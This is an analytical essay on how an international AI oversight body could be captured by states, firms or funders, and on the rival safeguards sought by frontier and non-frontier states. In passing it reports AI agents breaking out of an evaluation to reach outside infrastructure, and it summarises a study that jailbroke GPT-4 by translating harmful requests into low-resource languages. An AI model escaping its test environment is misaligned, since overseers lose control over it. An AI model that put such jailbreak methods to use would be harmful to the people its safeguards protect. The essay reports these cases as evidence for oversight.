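# Safeguards against capture of an international AI body

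## Capture and the international bodies proposed for AI

Governments, researchers and campaigners have proposed international organisations that would assess the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), test the most capable models, or inspect the sites where companies train them. Many governments are hesitant about such a body because they expect someone else to end up controlling it. This outcome is known as capture, in which a body's staff, findings or decisions serve one state, bloc, company or funder rather than the body's mandate.

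Four existing organisations supply most of the precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear energy and sends inspectors to check that states are not using it to make weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, to verify the destruction of stockpiles and visit plants that could make banned chemicals. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of seismic and other sensors that detect nuclear explosions, but its treaty has never entered into force and it cannot yet carry out inspections. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which does no inspections, relies on unpaid scientists to summarise published climate research, and governments approve the main summaries line by line.

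### Four routes to capture

A body can be captured through its staff, the information it holds, the votes that govern it, or the posts and money it depends on. A hypothetical agency that tests AI models for sixty member states can illustrate all four.

- The agency's chief tester is on secondment, a loan from a government that remains his employer. His ministry at home will decide his next promotion, and he gives that country's leading model the benefit of every doubt.
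- A colleague with access to the test files copies a description of one company's training method and passes it to a competitor in her own capital.
- The staff conclude that a model is dangerous, but the agency adopts findings only by consensus, that is, without formal objection. The state where the company has its headquarters objects.
- The director's contract runs out in the spring. She sits on a critical report because the foundation that pays a third of the budget, and has a say in her renewal, also owns shares in the company concerned.

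A rule that closes one of these routes to capture can leave the others open. Even if the agency had hired only incorruptible testers, the objecting state could still have suppressed their finding.

States can hold unequal power in an international body without capturing it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, notes that 13 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's Board of Governors go to states with advanced nuclear technology. That privilege is part of how the agency works, and states know about it when they join. It would become capture if those states pressed the staff to soften a finding about one of them. Capture can also happen without bribery or a plot, since a seconded tester may favor his home institution while believing that he is being fair.

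Allegations of capture are harder to deal with, since a government that dislikes a finding benefits from calling its authors captured, whether or not they are. Safeguards therefore have to work and be seen to work by the governments that distrust the body. Otherwise those governments will stay out, and a body that the main AI powers have not joined has little to inspect.

### A panel, an evaluator and an inspectorate

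How much damage capture does depends on the work of the body. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, sorted the possible institutions into four models, and two of those would act as watchdogs. One is a commission that builds scientific agreement on risks and opportunities, which they compare to the IPCC. The other is a governance organisation that sets safety standards, helps states apply them and possibly monitors compliance, which they compare to the IAEA among others. (Their remaining two models would spread access to AI and pool safety research.)

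The governance organisation combines two jobs that are better kept separate, because testing a model and entering a data centre expose the host to different losses. Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister, made a similar distinction at the UN in September 2026. He pointed to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for telecoms standards, for technical rules and to the IAEA for verification, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* Separating the two jobs gives three kinds of body: a scientific panel that summarises evidence, an evaluator that sets standards and tests models, and an inspectorate that enters sites.

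A captured scientific panel produces a biased report. This most harms governments with no experts of their own, which may delay action for years because a summary understated a risk. Ho and colleagues list politicisation among the main challenges for their commission. But a panel works largely from published evidence, so outside researchers can rebut its report, and the next report can correct it. The panel also holds few secrets worth stealing.

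A captured evaluator sets a biased pass mark, and the harm is greater when more depends on passing. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes a proposal for a body that would bring national AI safety authorities together, help to audit their rules and eventually set its own standards, with market access as one possible reward for compliance. Under this scheme, a threshold set slightly too low would let a dangerous model into every participating market, and a threshold written around one company's methods would shut out its competitors. Outsiders would struggle to detect the bias, because an evaluator has to keep many of its test questions confidential to stop developers from training their models on the answers, and few governments could rerun the tests even if they had the questions.

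Inspectors might see training code, the layout of a computing cluster or how a developer handles a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. If weights leave the developer's control, the harm cannot be reversed. An inspectorate could also make a false accusation. At the IAEA, inspectors' findings go to the Board of Governors, which can refer a state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise military action. Iran's case led to sanctions after an opposition group exposed its secret nuclear work in 2002. The inspectors in that case had found real violations, as Wasil and colleagues recount, but a doctored finding about a data centre would go through the same process. So would a doctored all-clear, which would help a state conceal violations.

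Fear of losing secrets can keep an inspectorate from being created. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection process, and it took defectors to expose the secret weapons programme that the Soviet Union ran in breach of it. Despite this, the United States later rejected a proposed verification method over concerns about proprietary information.

The most ambitious plans for AI would seem to need an inspectorate or some technical substitute for one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose halting dangerous advances in AI capability while keeping current, safe applications available. It is hard to imagine the United States or China agreeing to stop with only the other's promise to do the same.

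### What exists in December 2026

The UN has a scientific panel on AI, which released its first global assessment this year, but it has no body to test models. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test leading models under voluntary agreements with the companies. Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, asks why two countries should have that assurance and the other 191 should not. He also points out that no multilateral body has technical staff who can inspect a laboratory's work, and nothing reported from October to December has changed that.

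Even national testing arrangements depend on permission. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reported that on 11 October the Trump administration lifted a block that had stopped American laboratories from giving the British institute early access to their models. If the US government can block a close ally's testers, an international evaluator without a treaty behind it would have even less secure access.

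On 13 October, according to the same CNA report, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter calling for an international body to oversee AI systems capable of cyberattacks. The body would set industry-wide containment standards (rules for keeping a model inside its test environment) and keep a registry of significant security incidents, which would eventually be open to the public. The signatories consider voluntary commitments insufficient, and want developers to accept independent oversight and keep frontier models off outside networks at first. A series of escapes during testing prompted the letter. In July, for instance, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) broke out of an evaluation and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

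Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, and has argued that the escapes mainly reflect engineering failures. The signatories partly agree, and described some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, a news report on the Malaysian site Lowyat.NET. But poor engineering is also a reason for outside checks, so this concession weakens their proposal less than it might seem to. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, objected for a different reason, as she considers the EU's AI Act sufficient to deal with rogue systems.

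The proposed body would be mostly an evaluator, and a seemingly minor detail of its registry could allow capture. If incidents become public only "eventually", somebody has to decide when, and a company with a large contract pending, or the government that hosts it, would have a strong interest in that decision. Until publication, the staff would also hold descriptions of how particular systems failed, which an attacker would pay for.

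In September, 22 leaders called on UN members to explore an international institution for frontier AI, and Singapore proposed a UN framework convention. It remains open whether an international body would have enforcement powers or leave enforcement to national governments, as Biometric Update notes. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risk "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). He was speaking at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, which sought common principles and methods that each state could adapt, rather than a treaty or binding rules (Mediafax, *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, in Romanian). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the deadline falls to his successor. The UN General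 Assembly has scheduled an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December, ahead of a global dialogue in May 2027.

The United States and China have chosen arrangements with no third party. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, described the aims of their new bilateral dialogue before a November meeting in Shenzhen. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, these include sharing good practice in testing advanced models and a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Chinese and Western researchers have also explored how far the two countries could verify each other's safety commitments, in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026).

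In the United States, six companies that signed a voluntary White House accord in September agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the month to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays is exposed to financial capture from the start.

One new intergovernmental organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), does exist. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. WAICO's role is to coordinate standards, train specialists and run joint projects in civilian AI, not to carry out inspections.

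WAICO's founding agreement is still the closest thing to a real text on which to test the four routes to capture. Anna Sytnik did roughly that in *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The Intellectual Majority"), an opinion piece for the Russian daily Kommersant. She counts 38 founding states by August, none of them from the G7 or the European Union. Each member has one vote in the council, which decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority. The agreement does not require posts to rotate among regions or set up a standing mechanism for independent scientific advice. It also allows voluntary gifts from states, companies and individuals without capping any one donor's share or requiring a public register of receipts. Sytnik concludes that equal votes do not give members an equal part in preparing decisions. The agreement suggests that founders can design the voting rule carefully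 and neglect staffing and funding. None of this is evidence that anyone has captured WAICO, which is only months old.

### Frontier and non-frontier states

A frontier state is one whose companies train the most capable AI models, at present the United States and China. Every other state, including Germany, Canada, Laos and Barbados, is a non-frontier state. The grouping makes sense because all of them depend on models they do not control. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an American developer, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, and customers in rich and poor countries alike lost access.

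The non-frontier states otherwise have little in common. According to Mediafax, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, says that high-income countries have about 500 teams able to respond to AI incidents, while low-income countries have six. The British or German government might hope to place experts in an international body and check its work at home, but most governments could do neither.

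Officials in frontier states fear that foreign inspectors would pass their companies' secrets to rivals, and that a majority made up of states without such companies would vote for limits they would not have to bear themselves. President Trump has stated the American objection more broadly, saying that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

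Officials in non-frontier states fear that the United States, China or a few companies would staff and fund the body, approve their own models with little scrutiny and use the rules to hold everyone else back. Guterres voiced that worry in Shanghai in July, saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", Xinhua reported.

Some remedies would reassure one group but worry the other. Letting fewer people read an inspector's notes better protects a frontier company's secrets, but it forces a government without its own testing institute to take more on trust.

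## The frontier states' case for keeping control in their own hands

An inspected state carries most of the risk of an inspection. Suppose an international inspector leaks an American company's method for training its models. The company loses a lead that may have cost it billions of dollars, and the US government loses an economic and perhaps a military advantage. The inspector's agency suffers some embarrassment. The other member states lose nothing, and one or two may be using the method within a year. On this view, the state that stands to lose the secret should decide who comes in, what they may look at and where their notes go.

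Rivals would also sit on the agency's governing board. China, Russia and the United States all have seats on the IAEA's Board of Governors and would expect seats on the board of an AI inspectorate. The board would need to see some of the inspectors' findings to judge whether a state had broken the rules. American and Chinese officials could therefore trust every inspector and still expect information about their own data centres to reach the other government.

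The frontier states also worry about being outvoted. If every UN member joined and had one vote, the other 191 states could outvote the United States and China. A cap on the computing power used in training would barely affect Laos or Barbados, where no company is near it, but American and Chinese companies would have to abandon models they had planned. The frontier states can therefore object that countries barely affected by a limit should not set it. The best reply is that Laos and Barbados would still suffer from an accident with another country's model, and the non-frontier states base their own case on that.

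### American objections at the United Nations

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, gave the official American position to the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* quotes him as saying "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. According to the UN's transcript of the meeting, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he argued that heavy regulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that AI will serve tyranny. He also described a fixation on existential risk as an obstacle to progress. He offered deals instead of international rules, including a programme to export complete American AI systems to allies and trading partners.

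Kratsios would see even a body with perfect security as a foreign bureaucracy with a say over American companies. Neutral inspectors and confidentiality rules can address a government's fear of losing secrets, but not its objection to the body's existence. *Kratsios On AI*, a commentary from the Lexington Institute, an American think tank, welcomed his speech as notice that the UN would not dictate US policy on AI.

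The American position has changed before and may change again. In March 2024 the United States led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, noted that the tone had changed by the time Kratsios spoke. A treaty body would have to outlast several administrations, and other governments cannot assume that the present refusal will last or that the next president will drop it.

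In February 2026 the United States objected to a much weaker body, the UN General Assembly's 40-member scientific panel on AI, which writes reports and has no power to regulate or inspect anyone. When the Assembly was about to appoint the panel's members, the American representative asked for a recorded vote and lost it by 117 to 2. Only Paraguay voted with the United States, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the representative called the panel and the accompanying dialogue on AI governance a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should keep to its core missions and not try to regulate technologies that "will determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century". Eight days later Kratsios repeated the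 objection at a summit in New Delhi and warned against "bureaucracies and centralized control", as reported in AFP's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026).

American officials could cite the vote count as evidence for their case, since the country with the largest AI industry found only one ally in the chamber. But their strong opposition is odd, because the panel can do none of the things they fear. Ukraine made a much narrower complaint, objecting to one expert nominated by Russia over his links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. A good conflict-of-interest rule could settle a complaint like Ukraine's, but not the American one.

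### What China asks for

China voted for the panel, as did Russia and the United States' European allies, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). At the Security Council meeting where Kratsios spoke, Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice foreign minister, had supported a central role for the UN in governing AI, with rules based on broad consensus.

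The guarantees Ma requested mostly concern access to technology. He asked states to stop severing supply chains, to avoid stretching the idea of national security too far and to remove artificial technological barriers. He also opposed "high fences around a small yard", a phrase American officials had used for their export controls on advanced chips. In February, China's representative asked the new panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack AI expertise and equipment, as a core issue.

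Ma's speech contained no request for limits on foreign inspectors, and WAICO, which China was then proposing, has no inspectors. China can therefore support the organisation without opening Chinese data centres to inspection.

Asking for "broad consensus" also protects China less conspicuously than a refusal would, because it is hard to claim broad consensus for a rule that China opposes. China can also expect more support in a vote than the United States can. The Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, speaks at the UN as "the Group of 77 and China", and its representative regretted that the United States had forced a vote on the panel. No proposal at the UN has yet tested China's willingness to be inspected, so its stance there does not show that it is more willing than the United States.

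### Britain loses access and regains it

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. British testers should be the foreign testers America trusts most, because the two countries have shared signals intelligence since the 1940s and the institute had built working relationships with the main American developers. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which drew on a Politico report, attributes the request to the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg, whose account appeared in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

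Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute for the second time in a month. The company had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1, saying that the model was available only to a set of American organisations.

A senior American official explained the request by saying "Because they're American companies", and added that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. But earlier that month Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, had told a parliamentary committee that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, though he acknowledged that they had not received Mythos 5.1. The policy therefore either had exceptions or was newer than the official suggested.

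The timing was awkward for Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, who was in New York that week to propose that the institute take a leading part in overseeing AI, with Britain as an "honest broker" between other countries. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

The block did not last. On 11 October Reuters, citing the Telegraph, reported that the administration had reversed its request, and Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced the restored access the next day. Narayan had lobbied for the change, according to NDTV Profit, and he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. When a reporter asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but he was confident that the institute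 would be able to test the latest generation of models.

Washington's stated aim was to secure American systems before foreign partners received models that might be able to break into them. That is reasonable, since some of these models can find and exploit flaws in software, and every additional organisation that holds one is another target for thieves. But no American official accused the British testers of leaking anything, which means a good record on confidentiality was not enough to keep the institute's access. Washington wanted to examine the models first, and it would presumably want the same if the evaluator were an international body with sixty member states.

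A request to two companies was enough to cut off the institute's access, and Britain regained it little more than two weeks after the request became public. A country without a royal summit to offer might still not have access.

### American exemptions from earlier inspections

The United States has been negotiating over foreign inspectors for decades, and its record suggests what it would demand for AI.

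The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, which Congress passed in 1998, allows the president to refuse an inspection of any American facility if he decides the inspection may threaten national security. The convention gives members no general right of refusal. The act also forbids the transfer of samples taken in the United States to any laboratory abroad, because American chemical companies had worried that a foreign laboratory could work out the makeup of a valuable product from a small sample. For AI, the closest equivalent would be a rule that no copy of a model, its training code or its records may leave the country, so inspectors would have to do all their analysis on site.

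These two provisions weaken the convention for everyone. Any other member can claim the same right to refuse, and the United States would find it hard to object. Under the sample ban, other governments have to rely on tests done inside the country under suspicion, where they would least want them done. Scher and colleagues, in their draft AI agreement, cite the 1998 act as a precedent for making private companies comply with a treaty, but the act is an equally good precedent for exempting them.

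Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards, the agency's system of accounting and inspection, on all their nuclear material, but the five recognised nuclear powers need not. The United States volunteered in 1967 to open its civilian facilities, partly to answer complaints from countries such as West Germany and Japan that inspections would put their own nuclear industries at a disadvantage. The resulting agreement, in force since 1980, excludes any facility with direct national security significance, and the US government decides which facilities those are. A later protocol widened the agency's access but has a similar exclusion. China has had a voluntary agreement since 1989 and also chooses which facilities to offer.

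These exclusions did limited damage because the safeguards were meant to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, and everyone already knew that the United States and China had them. Similar exclusions would do more damage to an AI agreement that limited what the frontier states could build. A government that wanted to break such a limit would do it at a military or intelligence site, which a national security exclusion would hide from view.

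The United States refused inspections for biological weapons altogether. Negotiators in Geneva had spent more than six years on a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations to the Biological Weapons Convention. In July 2001 the American delegation announced that it could not support the draft, and the talks collapsed. The delegation argued that the measures would not catch a state determined to cheat, because biological work is easy to hide and much of the equipment has ordinary uses. It also argued that they would put defence secrets and confidential business information at risk. Both objections also apply to AI. If inspections are poor at finding violations, an honest state could expose its trade secrets and still learn little about a dishonest one.

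The United States has accepted intrusive inspection when it could inspect its main rival in return and no international secretariat stood between them. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, Soviet inspectors monitored a rocket plant in Magna, Utah, from outside, while Americans did the same at Votkinsk in Russia. The inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving the plants but could not go inside. The START I treaty of 1991 led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. American governments have been much less willing to admit inspectors who answer to a large organisation and offer nothing comparable in exchange.

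### A draft agreement run by two powers

The fullest design of this bilateral kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation whose leaders expect superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods to kill everyone. Scher and colleagues published it in 2025 as a complete draft treaty with commentary. Many countries would join, but the United States and China would run it.

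The draft limits the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach the lower figure and two years to reach the upper one. Any larger cluster of chips would have to be in a declared site, under continuous monitoring. The ban would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, which took about three times the permitted maximum.

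The rules on control are as follows:

- An Executive Council oversees everything, and its initial members are the United States and China. It takes decisions by consensus, so either can stop one.
- A Coalition Technical Body does the daily work. Each council member can veto its decisions. Its director-general can tighten some limits at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.
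- The council appoints the director-general for four years, renewable once, and can recall them. It also sets the budget, which council members alone pay for.
- An approved training run needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present at the site. Either side may withhold it. The inspectors may not take data or storage devices away with them.
- Any party may request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, but the council has to agree by consensus. The host then has 24 hours to grant access.
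- Both the inspected party and the party that made the request must approve the members of the inspection team, and there can be at most 20 such inspections a year in one party's territory.
- The technical body passes everything it receives or generates to the American and Chinese governments, without filtering, so that each can reach its own conclusions.

This is a coherent answer to the fear of a captured staff. A neutral inspectorate works only if both powers believe it is neutral. The draft relies instead on the mutual suspicion that already exists between the United States and China. Each country has its own people present and receives the same raw material as the other, so an official who slanted a report in China's favour would achieve little if an American team had watched the same training run.

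The draft does much less to protect secrecy. Before a supervised run, a developer must give the technical body supervised, logged access to all the training code and data. The body can also ask for copies of the model during and after training. Another article bars parties from gaining access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees, and inspectors on challenge inspections may report only what is relevant to the agreement. Yet the rule on unfiltered information seems to give both governments whatever the technical body holds. Read literally, it could let a Chinese official receive an American company's training code through the body's ordinary channels. Scher and colleagues concede that verification risks leaking sensitive information and that the agreement would give up the American lead in AI, but they consider both worth accepting to avoid extinction.

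An agreement that banned training frontier models would make a stolen training method less valuable, because the thief could not legally use it at scale. But the method would regain its value as soon as the agreement collapsed, and a government that expected a collapse would have strong reason to collect such methods before then.

The technical body could also rely more on automated monitoring and less on physical access by foreigners at facilities that matter for national security. This is milder than the nuclear exclusions because the sites stay within the system. But inspectors would still see least of the places where a government would be most likely to cheat, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that unequal treatment could make the agreement look unfair.

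### Who inspects the council?

If American intelligence found signs of an undeclared data centre in western China and the United States asked for a challenge inspection, China could refuse. It is one of the two states that must consent, and the article on challenge inspections does not require an accused member to stand aside. The United States could also refuse if it were the accused. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision. Approving the inspectors jointly gives the accused another chance to delay, although lists agreed in advance would help.

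The United States would still have other sources of information after a refusal. Monitoring at declared sites would continue, and the draft forbids parties to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote surveillance. It also protects whistleblowers and requires parties to offer them asylum. A suspicious refusal would itself be informative. But the draft's last resort against a hidden project is force. A party with credible evidence may take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware, and other parties agree not to retaliate if the action meets the treaty's conditions. The council reviews each action afterwards, but the state that carried it out presumably has a veto there too. After a blocked inspection, a council member therefore has to choose between doing nothing and acting alone on intelligence it could not confirm, which is an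 alarming choice for a treaty to create between two nuclear powers.

The other parties have obligations under the draft but no vote on the council. A French company that wanted to do a medium-sized training run in Paris would need the consent of American and Chinese inspectors, and would have to show its code to a body that reports to both governments. Each party has a representative in the division that decides which AI research to restrict, but either council member can veto that division's changes. The council may invite other states to its discussions and show them sensitive information. It may also admit new members, and Scher and colleagues expect some powerful states to join only on terms that suit them. They argue that the small council reflects where power over AI lies and can respond quickly.

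Mutual suspicion also protects third states only while it lasts. The draft makes it hard for either power to sway the technical body alone, but the two powers together could raise the training limits, overlook each other's military sites or restrict sales of chip-making equipment to a competitor. A government that objected could recommend an amendment, which the council would have to consider but could reject. It could also leave the agreement, but the remaining members would then by default refuse to sell it AI chips.

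## The non-frontier states' case for an equal share of control

Officials in many non-frontier states expect any AI body to leave them dependent on the frontier states, though less severely than a French company that needed American and Chinese permission to train a model in Paris. They argue that this can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, even if an agency's founders forbid its staff to take instructions from governments and its director hires strictly on merit. In this field merit largely means having worked on frontier models, and most people who have done that worked for a few companies in the United States or China. Those companies also supply most of the evidence about their own models. The agency's testers need advanced chips, whose export the US government can restrict, and the largest dues come from the largest economies. Because the agency's staff, evidence and money all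 come from the same places, its officials will tend to see AI as the frontier states do.

Who controls the agency affects which dangers it looks for. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach took harmful requests that GPT-4 almost always refused in English and translated them into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scottish Gaelic. An attacker who could try several of these languages got a harmful answer to 79 per cent of the requests. GPT-4 is an old model, and the result doesn't show how today's systems handle Zulu. But a team that tested only in English would have approved a safeguard that failed in languages spoken by millions of people, and a South African tester might well have thought to try Zulu.

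Non-frontier states also argue that an equal share of control is fairer. Few people think the owner of a chemical plant should have more say than the neighbours over how safe the plant must be. Similarly, if an AI system trained in California or Hangzhou can break into a hospital's computers in Nairobi, Kenyans bear part of the risk of training it. On this view, Kenya should have a vote on the limits because its citizens are exposed, even if it has no frontier company.

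### An order that switched off two models

The American suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 gave these states a concrete example of their dependence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company received the order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. The order covered Fable 5, which the public could use, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards and fewer users. It applied even to foreign nationals living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes it as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

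The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get round the safeguards on Fable 5, and it disputed the jailbreak's importance. Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* that the company said models already on the market could do the same things, and that applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but foreign governments had no way to judge who was right, and the order took effect before they could ask.

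According to Accascina, about two weeks later the Commerce Department let roughly a hundred American institutions use Anthropic's most capable model again, and European officials complained publicly about depending on decisions made in Washington. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, but this gave Britain no say in the suspension.

The same order could have applied to an international evaluator. If the hypothetical agency with sixty member states had its laboratory in New York, the order would have stopped its Brazilian and Indian testers from working there, while their American colleagues could, at least in principle, have continued.

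An equal vote in such an agency would not have stopped the order, because the order rested on American law. The episode is better evidence for a treaty guarantee of access, or for testing capacity that no single government can shut down, than for any particular voting rule.

### What these states ask for

The simplest demand is one state, one vote, as in the UN General Assembly. Under that rule Laos and the United States have equal votes, and a frontier state has to persuade others before it can set a limit or block one.

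A body with 190 members usually hands its regular business to a smaller council, so these states also want seats reserved for each region. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council reserves nine seats each for Africa and Asia, seven for Latin America and the Caribbean, five for Eastern Europe, and ten for Western Europe and its allies. The remaining seat alternates between Asia and Latin America and the Caribbean. Within each region, some of the seats normally go to the countries with the largest chemical industries. An AI body could copy this arrangement, which gives industrial powers some of the seats but not all of them.

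Staff quotas would limit how many officials come from any one country or region, but they may not give states equal shares. The UN Secretariat calculates a desirable range of professional posts for each member, using a formula that gives 55 per cent of the weight to the member's budget contribution, 40 per cent to membership itself and only 5 per cent to population. A similar quota would reserve many of an AI agency's posts for the states whose influence already worries the others. A more equal quota would spread the posts more widely, but the agency might struggle to fill them with people who can test a frontier model.

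Many developing countries also want governments to help choose a body's experts. A selection committee in New York or Geneva is likely to know a Stanford professor but not the person who runs the computer emergency team in Dakar. Senegal's government knows her and could nominate her, but she may then feel she owes the government her place.

Access to results and testing capacity would address dependence more directly. Accascina suggests that the UN start with a small standing evaluation unit, built from assets it already owns, such as its International Computing Centre. The UN would invite the companies to extend their voluntary agreements with the American and British institutes to this unit. He compares the result to nuclear safeguards, which give people in countries without nuclear programmes assurance that their own governments could not provide. The proposal is cheap and needs no treaty,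 but the unit would be as exposed as the British institute was in September, when one request from the White House cut off its access.

### Two views of the UN panel

Governments disagreed widely about these remedies in the talks that created the UN's scientific panel on AI. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His bloc wanted a loose link through which governments could give the panel administrative and governance guidance, and it wanted governments to have a greater role in nominating the experts. Richer states "fervently opposed" any channel through which a government might influence the panel.

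Both groups wanted to protect the panel from large technology companies, and both were wary of the UN's own agencies, which compete for mandates and shrinking donations. Oweke doubts that the protection against companies will work, since four of the forty experts hold their main jobs at big American technology firms. This is the account of one negotiator who took a side in the dispute, and a European delegate might describe his bloc's proposal as less modest than he does.

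Richer states largely won the argument over independence, leaving the panel's rules vague in other respects. The dispute divided richer states from poorer ones, rather than frontier states from non-frontier ones. Germany depends on American models much as Kenya does, but it has plenty of scientists who might plausibly join an expert panel, so it loses little when members are selected on merit.

The two sides had different dangers in mind when they judged the channel. Suppose the panel is drafting a chapter on employment, and the Kenyan government writes to ask for more about data labelling, the low-paid work of sorting and tagging examples for AI systems that many Kenyans do for foreign companies. Kenyan officials see the letter as correcting experts who have never met a data labeller, while German officials may see it as a ministry telling scientists what to write. If the American government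 asked the panel to soften a passage about an American company, the Kenyan and German officials might well swap opinions.

That second letter is the main weakness in the developing countries' proposal. A channel open to Kenya would also be open to the United States and China, which could assign whole teams to comment on drafts while Kenya sent one overworked diplomat. Oweke fairly replies that governments tend to ignore assessments they had no part in. The IPCC, where governments help to set the questions and approve the summaries, has persuaded many of them to take its reports seriously. But its approval sessions have become harder as climate politics has worsened, and each of its cycles takes six or seven years, while the AI panel has to report every year.

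### The declaration of September 2026

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland published a joint appeal for oversight of frontier AI, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It has 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. The countries are Norway, Finland, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Spain, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

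The signatories ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to share reports of serious incidents and to make sure every region has access to scientific expertise and "trusted evaluation". They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

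The text does not cover how this institution would be controlled, including its votes, regional seats, staffing and nomination of experts. That may be why governments as different as Germany's and Kenya's could sign it. The text's request for evaluation in every region meets part of the non-frontier states' case, but a country can receive trusted evaluations without any say in how the evaluators work.

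The declaration is not binding. It creates no agency and sets no thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. By the next day, 21 countries and the Commission had signed, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not. Most of the governments pushing for global safeguards buy AI rather than build it, as Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες* noted, drawing on the Wall Street Journal.

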